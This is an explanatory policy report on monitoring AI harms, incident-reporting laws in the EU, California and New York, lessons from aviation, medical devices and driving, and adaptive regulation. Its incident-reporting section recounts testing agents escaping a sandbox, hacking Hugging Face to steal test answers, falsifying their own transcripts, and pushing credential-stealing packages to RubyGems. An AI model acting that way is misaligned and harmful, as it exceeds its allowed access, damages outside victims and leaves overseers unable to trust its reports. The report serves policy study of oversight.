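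Slow social change is hard to attribute to AI even with good data. If young people became lonelier over ten years while chatbots spread, AI might have contributed, lonely people might have turned to chatbots, or both trends might have had another cause. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot for a few weeks, but they can't run a similar experiment on a large part of a country's population throughout childhood. AISI's trends report focuses on effects closely tied to what models can do and leaves out more diffuse economic effects, which are harder to attribute to AI.

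Governments could improve their chances of detecting AI's effects by collecting baseline data early and comparing places that adopt AI at different times. If one school district introduces an AI tutor two years before a similar district does, researchers can compare how their students' results change. This gets harder once almost everyone uses AI, because few people are left to compare them with.

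### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their politics. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. Some AI companies already scan chats to find state-backed hackers. Stein and Dunlop compare the extreme version of this to much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on people's phones. Misreading a conversation is more serious when a government does it, because it can arrest someone, whereas a company may close an account. Even people with nothing to hide might stop asking a chatbot about a sensitive illness if they thought officials could read the question.

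Governments could collect only totals. Payment companies already give Britain's Office for National Statistics aggregated data, which it uses to track the economy without following individual shoppers. AI companies could report how many requests came from each industry or region. Stein and colleagues note that companies may still object, because such figures could reveal gaps in the market to their competitors.

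Totals can expose individuals when groups are small. OpenAI (2026) therefore publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups, removes identifying details from messages before automated systems classify them, and uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the statistics. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a simple count of people, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published count will be off by about 10 on average. That error hardly matters for a group of 40,000 users, but a count of 40 could be published as 30 or 50.

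These protections therefore hide small groups, which may include the people most at risk. OpenAI also excludes users who say they are under 18 and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training. Excluding children is a sensible way to protect their privacy, but it means the published data can't show how they use ChatGPT, even though AISI considers young people especially vulnerable to emotional dependence.

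Researchers can instead ask people to donate their conversations. The WildChat project collected a million ChatGPT conversations with users' consent. Donated chats let researchers study details that totals don't show, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or encourages a delusion. But people who know others will read their chats may leave out the most revealing ones, and hardly anyone will donate a conversation about committing a crime.

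Stein and Dunlop also raise the possibility of limiting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This seems the most promising compromise for harms such as biased hiring. An employer that ranks thousands of CVs has a much weaker claim to secrecy than someone confiding in a chatbot, and a regulator could check the rankings without reading anyone's private conversations. For emotional dependence, governments would still have to rely mostly on surveys and volunteers.

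## Does incident reporting prevent repeated harm?

An AI incident report explains how an AI system caused harm in a particular case or, under some definitions, nearly did. Usage data can show how many people rely on AI and for what, but they rarely explain how an accident happened. Airlines have learned from incident reports for decades, and regulators have used them to get faults fixed in self-driving cars. Official reporting of AI incidents is much newer, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents repeated harm.

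### From an incident to a correction

For a report to protect anyone else, six things have to happen:

1. Someone detects the incident and realises that AI was involved.
2. A legal definition covers it, so somebody has a duty to report it.
3. The report arrives soon enough to be useful.
4. The recipient has the staff and legal power to investigate.
5. Whoever controls the system corrects the cause.
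6. Other organisations with the same weakness hear about it.

If each of the six steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of incidents would get through all of them. Perfecting one step would raise the share to 33%. But if one step worked only 10% of the time, no more than 10% of incidents could get through, however good the other five were.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They differ in who files reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is filed. The right choices depend on the system's purpose. Stein and colleagues distinguish between the purposes of learning and accountability, which can conflict because people who expect punishment have a reason to leave out details others could learn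 from.

### The Hugging Face breach

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested almost every step. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents in a computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to the news site Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

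Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts, which developers would normally check.

California's reporting law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI published the news voluntarily and also reported it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on the most capable models.

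There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, notes that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. An Australian government health portal was breached in June, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident. A report in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, might have led officials to ask how OpenAI contained its agents, but it might also have gone unread.

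The AI Office had limited capacity to investigate. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI voluntarily handed over documents, as did Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organisations during testing. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

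OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. Perhaps the publicity made them check their own records, or made it harder to justify staying silent. Other developers learned about the problem from the news, not from a regulator.

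### Who must report, and how quickly

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
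| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | National market regulator | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
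| What the public sees | No routine publication | No routine publication | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly report |
| In force on 6 December 2026? | No | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 |

Lawmakers postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Until December 2027, the provider of a CV-screening tool that illegally rejects applicants has no duty under the AI Act to report the rejections. Many member states were not ready to receive such reports anyway. In June, only nine of the 27 had fully designated the required authorities, according to the news site Forkast.

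SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them apply only after harm has happened. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. They also point out that the duty to report is circular, because it begins only once the developer knows that a model deceived someone, and finding that out often takes an investigation. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way.

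Even when a developer must report an incident, the state may learn little about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* explains that a report needs only the date, a brief description of what happened, the reason the law covers it and whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't authorise the emergency office to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

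### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU's definition has a different weakness. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, meaning complete products with a particular use. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for the underlying models but kept the old definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
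- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Herbosch tests the Hugging Face breach against this list. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious violation of rights. That leaves harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, an attack by 700 agents on another company's servers would therefore not be a serious incident, although a fire in a server room could be.

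The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording could mean only attacks on a model, but one of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so Herbosch argues that the model can also be the attacker. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this view by requiring a report if a model's involvement led to a serious breach, but neither the code nor the guidelines bind the courts.

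The broad reading fits the rule's purpose much better, since regulators can learn more from escaped agents than from a fire. But a company that could face a fine is entitled to know in advance what it has to report. The Commission could resolve much of this ambiguity by amending its guidelines to state that attacks by a model must be reported and to clarify whether near misses must be too.

Which models the AI Act covers is also disputed. The Act mainly applies to models placed on the EU market, but the main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, was also involved. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement brings the whole incident under the reporting duty, including the internal model's role. An attack by internal models alone might not have to be reported.

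Some lawyers go further and argue that the AI Act doesn't cover testing at all, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission opens formal investigations, it may have to defend that view in court.

### Shared formats, voluntary databases and the US-China channel

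Three countries that receive reports about the same faulty hospital tool may not notice the connection if each records the reports differently. In February 2025, the OECD proposed a common format in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. It has 29 criteria, such as the system involved, the type of harm and the people affected, and seven of the 29 are mandatory for reports that use the format. The format makes reports easier to combine, but it doesn't require anyone to file one.

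Voluntary databases can collect incidents without waiting for official reports. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, takes accounts from the public and the press, and the OECD's monitor gathers them from the news. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Stein and colleagues credit such databases with helping researchers classify and measure harms. They suggest that governments start by monitoring the same public sources, which costs little.

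Incident counts can't show how often AI causes harm, because journalists are more likely to cover a fatal crash or a fake video of a celebrity than a wrongly rejected benefit claim. The people who run an incident database also can't demand a company's internal records, so they may document that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without being able to find out why it did or whether the company has fixed the problem.

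Some incidents will cross borders between rival countries. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

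A channel between governments is more useful if both sides have agreed when to use it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation. An AI equivalent would need a similarly clear trigger, such as an agent that its developer can no longer stop. Otherwise each government could decide what to report, and would have reasons to keep quiet about its most capable systems.

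### What happened after official AI reports

There are no public totals yet for AI incident reports in the EU or California. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The request suggests that the reporting system had not already given the Commission complete information.

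OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led to questions from the AI Office and may lead to a fine of up to 3% of the company's yearly sales. This is some evidence that the AI Office follows up on reports, but it doesn't yet show that the rules have prevented another breakout. The longest records of how incident reporting affects safety come from other fields.

### Medical devices

US medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined these reports for about 950 machine-learning devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of devices.

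Some of the other devices probably had unreported faults. The recall study by Lee and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 60 devices from a similar group.

Part of the problem is that the reporting form suits hardware better than software that learns from data. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if a tumour detector gradually becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, no single scan looks like a malfunction. Doctors may see only a few more missed tumours a year, which could also be chance. Babic and colleagues conclude that the existing system is not good enough to assess the safety of devices that use such software, and they suggest changes to what it collects. For gradual failures, regular accuracy checks would probably reveal more than extra incident reports.

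### Automated driving

In 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was on in the 30 seconds before impact. The first results, covering about ten months, included 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas.

These numbers don't show that Teslas were more dangerous. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors had to wait for a customer to complain, and a company that is better at detecting incidents can look worse than one that misses them. The figures also did not account for how many miles each company's cars had driven with the software on.

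The order was more useful for investigating individual cases. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator.

The following month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change their behavior after a collision. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. One crash therefore led to a correction in every car, which is what a reporting system should achieve. This doesn't show that reporting reduced crashes overall, because companies were improving their software throughout this period and would have had good reason to fix this fault anyway.

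### Aviation's confidential system

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly after controllers cleared their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

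The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names, look for patterns and warn the people who can fix the problem. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people who have committed another violation in the past five years.

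NASA has received more than two million reports, so people are clearly willing to use the system. Its effect on deaths is harder to isolate, partly because US regulators also responded to the TWA crash by requiring large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about one airport could just mean that its pilots have become more willing to file them.

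Research on incident reporting in other fields suggests that the response to reports matters a great deal. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They also cite research that found investigations by transport safety boards had sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One plausible reason is that richer countries can better afford to act on the findings.

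### Getting companies to report

An AI developer has less reason to report a problem than a pilot does. The pilot may die if nobody fixes it, while most of the harm from a faulty model falls on people other than its developer. Developers can also avoid finding embarrassing problems by not looking for them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the developers choose which assessments to carry out.

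The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also proposes replacing vague reporting conditions with observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or attacking another computer system on its own. Developers would have to report these events even if they caused no harm, along with near misses. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models.

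Victims and employees can report some of the incidents that developers don't. If developers reported half of all incidents and victims independently reported 40%, the regulator would learn of 70%. Victims may also disclose an incident sooner, as in the Hugging Face breach, where the victim went public five days before the developer. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may know about an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

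Fear of legal trouble gives developers another reason not to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI sees a reasonable argument that US computer-crime law could apply to developers whose agents hack other companies, so a report might help prosecutors. Suppose a company that reports an incident has a 10% chance of a $100 million fine, while a company that stays silent has a 5% chance of being caught and fined $150 million. The expected fine is $10 million for reporting and $7.5 million for staying silent. Halving the fine for companies that report would lower their expected fine to $5 million, making reporting cheaper than staying silent.

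The EU's code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could also promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. A full exemption from penalties would go too far, because a careless company could then escape punishment just by reporting. Aviation offers a sensible model, which protects prompt reports of unintentional mistakes but gives no protection for crimes or repeated violations.

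OpenAI has asked California to tighten SB 53, a law it once opposed. That may partly reflect self-interest, since a company that discloses voluntarily looks worse than competitors that don't, and requiring them all to disclose would remove this disadvantage. In November, California officials recommended wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

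### Handling the reports

A wider reporting duty could produce more reports than regulators can review. At one serious harm a week per million users, the rate in the earlier chatbot example, OpenAI alone would file about 1,200 reports a week, or about 33 for each of the AI Office's 36 evaluation staff. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, includes the triage of incident information in its list of decisions California still has to make.

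If lawmakers narrow the definition of a reportable incident to reduce the reporting load, they lose early warnings. Arnold and Llerena instead propose matching the reporting process to the urgency of the incident. A developer could send a short notice of a dangerous event immediately and a full account once it was under control. It could group less urgent events into periodic reports. Regulators would still need the power to demand details, because neither they nor developers can know in advance which facts will matter.

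Incident reports don't always have to go to an AI regulator. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest that existing agencies could deal with many of the risks that reports uncover. A central AI office could pass a report about a faulty diagnostic tool to a medical regulator, which already knows how to investigate one.

Warnings also have to reach other developers. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government, but not with companies whose models may have the same flaw. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting the state send those companies confidential alerts and publish anonymised findings. Confidentiality is important at first because a detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help other agents do the same. There is much less reason for secrecy once developers have fixed the flaw.

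### When nobody is responsible for reporting

All the duties in the table fall on a provider or developer. Reporting works fairly well for a hosted model, because the provider can look up what happened. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer may never hear about the crime. The EU's duty also applies to open-weight models with systemic risk, but a developer can report only what it learns. The only person who knows what went wrong may be someone who modified the model, and that person may also have committed the crime.

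Reports therefore have to come from elsewhere. Companies that run open models for customers could report serious incidents on their servers, and businesses that build products on the models could do the same. Stein and colleagues mention an ombudsman to whom the public could report harm from AI. Hospitals, banks and police forces could record whether AI played a part in the incidents they already handle, though they often won't be able to tell which model someone used.

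Correction is also harder, because the developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded. But reports can still protect potential victims. If several banks describe the same AI-generated voice scam, other banks can change how they verify callers, even if nobody identifies the model or the person running it.

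## Can rules change as harms become known?

Incident reports and monitoring are of little use to a government that can't act on what it learns. Governments can slow the adoption of AI until the harms are clearer, or allow it under rules that officials can revise. Economists disagree about how much slowing adoption helps, mainly because they make different assumptions about how society discovers harm.

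### Whether to slow adoption while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes an economic case for adopting new technology slowly. In its model, every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case the harm begins at an unknown date and some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. For example, if schools come to rely on chatbots that later prove bad for learning, the schools may be unable to give them up.

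The model also assumes that a more capable technology would do more harm, and that society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, no matter how many industries use the technology. If μ is the probability that the technology is harmful and λ is the rate at which the harm would appear, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) while no harm appears. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without harm and about 3% after 40.

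An industry should switch to a new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That expected loss is μλη times the value of the future damage and lost output, where η is the probability that the industry can't switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, η is 50%, and a harmful technology does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. On the best path, the technology then takes about 40 years to reach every industry. Their formula gives only about 3% of industries after 20 years and 29% after 30, since most should wait until a disaster looks unlikely.

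If the technology improves faster, the best path takes even longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology would do more damage if it proved harmful, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with benefits that will keep growing for decades.

These figures are a poor guide to how long AI adoption should take. The 20% is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the other numbers are also uncertain. The result about faster improvement also holds only if the damage is large. If even a harmful technology would produce more than it destroyed, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

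Companies left to themselves will adopt the technology too early, because other people bear part of the damage. A tax could correct this. If a disaster in one industry would cost outsiders twice that industry's output, the tax in the 40-year example would start at about 71% of output and fall to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. The government would need to know the likely damage in each industry, since a uniform tax can delay adoption but can't make the most dangerous industries adopt it last. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest the simpler option of keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

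*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that harm shows up only when people use a technology, so a government learns nothing by waiting. In the paper's basic model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal it. If the government can reverse adoption, it may do better to speed adoption up, sometimes even when it initially expects the harm to exceed the benefit. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic government more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn about the harm.

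A simple example illustrates both views. Suppose that using a technology yields a benefit of 10 per period, and there is a 20% chance that it also causes harm of 60 per period. After one period of use, people learn whether it is harmful. Adopting it now is worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average in the first period. In the second period, the government keeps the technology only if it is harmless, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and brings the total to 6. If the harm continues through the second period even after use stops, that subtracts another 12 on average, and the total is −6.

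The government could also wait for one period. If research can show whether the technology is harmful without anyone using it, the government can then adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 8. If only use can show this, the government learns nothing by waiting. Adoption would still be worth −2, so the government does better not to adopt, which is worth 0.

| | Harm stops when use stops | Harm continues for the second period |
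|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 6 | −6 |
| Wait, and research reveals the harm | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, but only use can reveal it | 0 | 0 |

Adopting a technology now is the best choice only when its harm would end once people stopped using it and research can't find that harm. When the harm would end with use, waiting is better than adopting now only if research would catch more than 80% of harmful technologies.

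A trial with a tenth of the users could be better than either if it were certain to reveal any harm. It would be worth 7.8 if the harm ended when use ended, and 6.6 if the harm continued. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans's article in Project Syndicate, recommends small experiments of this kind instead of a pause. But in Gans's model, a trial of that size has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm. A clean result would lower the probability of harm from 20% to about 18%, which is still too high to justify adoption, so the trial would be a small waste.

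Trials are better at detecting common harms than rare ones. A trial in a few schools could show within a year that an AI tutor makes pupils worse at arithmetic, but it would probably miss a failure that affects one pupil in a million.

Better protection also changes the answer. If backups and other defences cut the possible harm from 60 to 30, adopting now is worth 12 when the harm stops when use stops, compared with 8 for waiting for research. If the harm continues after use stops, adopting now is worth only 6, so waiting is still slightly better. The first camp worries most about harms that continue, such as an engineered virus, and for these waiting is better in every case in the example. The third camp's argument is strongest for hosted products whose faults appear quickly and stop when the provider fixes them.

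In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by waiting and by use. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company double the number of banks using its AI agent every six months unless monitoring reveals a problem.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the developer knows more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. Roughly, a developer that grows more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and that caution also benefits everyone else. When there are finitely many possible levels of adoption, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. The regulator must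 be able to measure and limit growth, which is feasible for a hosted model but not for one that people can download and copy.

### Tools for changing rules

Adaptive regulation means rules designed from the start to be revised as evidence arrives. Legislatures and regulators can write such rules in several ways.

| Tool | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Officials must re-examine a rule by a set date | They miss the date, or write a report that changes nothing |
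| Sunset clause | The rule expires unless lawmakers renew it | A useful rule lapses because lawmakers can't agree |
| Amendable threshold | Officials can change a number without passing a new law | The number measures the wrong thing |
| Sandbox | A regulator supervises companies as they try out a product, sometimes under lighter rules | The trial is too small to reveal rare harms |
| Evidence trigger | A duty starts or ends when specified evidence appears | People delay the evidence or dispute it |

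A rule with a scheduled review stays in force if lawmakers do nothing, while a rule with a sunset clause expires. A sunset clause therefore suits an emergency restriction that governments might otherwise keep out of habit, such as a temporary limit on a new model. It is riskier for a basic protection, such as a duty to report deaths.

Regulators can also combine these tools. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing for medicines. The regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and only for patients whose likely benefits justify the risk. It then follows those patients through registries and electronic health records, and changes the drug's label and licence as results come in. Under traditional licensing, many patients take a new drug without anyone recording what happens to them. An AI regulator could similarly let ten hospitals use a diagnostic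 tool first, on condition that they check its results.

### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses several of these tools. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

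The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

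Officials need this flexibility because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as it did for image classification, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 6 × 10^23 in three years. To keep covering models with that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold 16-fold, which could bring hundreds of models under the rules, many from small companies.

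But if the Commission wanted to cover only the few most advanced models, it would have to raise the threshold as training runs grew. Being able to amend the number easily doesn't settle which aim is right, and Toner's distinction between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability describes the same choice. For a small model with one dangerous skill, the power to designate individual models may be more useful than the threshold.

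The Act also schedules reviews. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It can add high-risk uses itself, within areas the Act already names, but a new ban requires legislation. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object.

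### Five programmes out of 32

Governments often promise to review their rules, but they often break that promise. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that routinely updated old rules. Presidents of both parties had ordered such reviews since the 1970s. They collected 32 initiatives, most concerning health, safety or the environment, and checked whether each had been carried out and had substantively changed rules.

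More than half failed this check. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team couldn't confirm that an agency had kept any of them. Some of the remaining initiatives changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others collected evidence but left the rules as they were. The road safety regulator, for example, published studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

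Five programmes both collected new evidence and were committed to reconsidering the rules. They covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

Air pollution is the most developed case. In 1977, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards every five years. Scientists at the agency summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on particles in the air, timed to inform the coming reviews.

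The agency first measured total suspended particles, mainly out of concern about visible black smoke. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it shifted its standards to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added limits for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that rules on particles account for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all US regulation, though these estimates are very uncertain.

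In aviation, crashes trigger the reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each crash and recommends changes, while a separate agency certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

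All five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from those who decided on the rule, which made it harder for officials to adjust the science to suit a policy. Where the team could trace a programme's origin, the push usually came from outside the agency, often from Congress. A known review date, or the certainty that someone would investigate the next crash, gave researchers and funders a reason to produce useful evidence.

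Even these programmes had problems. The EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. The drug programme was weak because busy doctors had little reason to report suspected side effects. The nutrition reviews lost their regular funding, and each one now depends on finding sponsors. A 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed money from nine government agencies, two of them Canadian.

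The survey was exploratory, and its five cases can't prove that these features cause success, since other programmes may have had the same features and failed. Still, the cases suggest it is useful for governments to ask where the new evidence for any adaptive AI rule will come from and who has to act on it.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU first formally amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI built into products by a year. The National Law Review lists hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. Cooley, another law firm, notes that the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were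 due to start.

The reason was that technical standards, systems for checking compliance and the Commission's guidelines were not ready, as COBALT explains. Without them, a company that sells CV-screening software would have had to meet broad legal requirements, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, but would not have known which tests would satisfy a regulator.

The Commission had first proposed an evidence trigger. Under its November 2025 draft, the duties would have started once the standards and other support were available, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes. Companies would not have had to comply before the standards existed, but the start date would have been uncertain, and any company helping to write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier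 to plan for. If the standards are still unfinished in 2027, however, companies could have to comply without them.

By McCray and colleagues' test, lawmakers mostly changed the rules without learning. They postponed the duties for reasons other than new evidence that hiring software was safer than they had thought. They also delayed AI sandboxes, one way of getting such evidence. According to VdA, member states now have until August 2027 to set them up, a year later than planned.

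The postponement leaves people less protected, although existing laws against discrimination still apply to hiring software. If 10,000 qualified applicants a month lose interviews because of faults that the new duties would have prevented, a 16-month delay affects 160,000 people. Nobody knows the real number, and enforcing unclear duties might have prevented few of these cases.

The Omnibus also shows that lawmakers can tighten and loosen a law at the same time. It added new prohibited practices, but it also lets the Commission limit how the AI Act applies where other product laws already have similar requirements. According to SCL, the aim is to avoid making companies comply twice. This is sensible if the other law covers the same risk, but it gives each industry a reason to argue that the law it already follows is enough.

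### The US order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a threshold that officials can move much more easily. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

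A threshold based on hacking tests is better targeted than one based on computation, because it can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking and leave out a large one that isn't. But outsiders can't check a classified test. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, while a hospital that might need the model or a researcher who thinks the threshold is too high cannot examine the decision.

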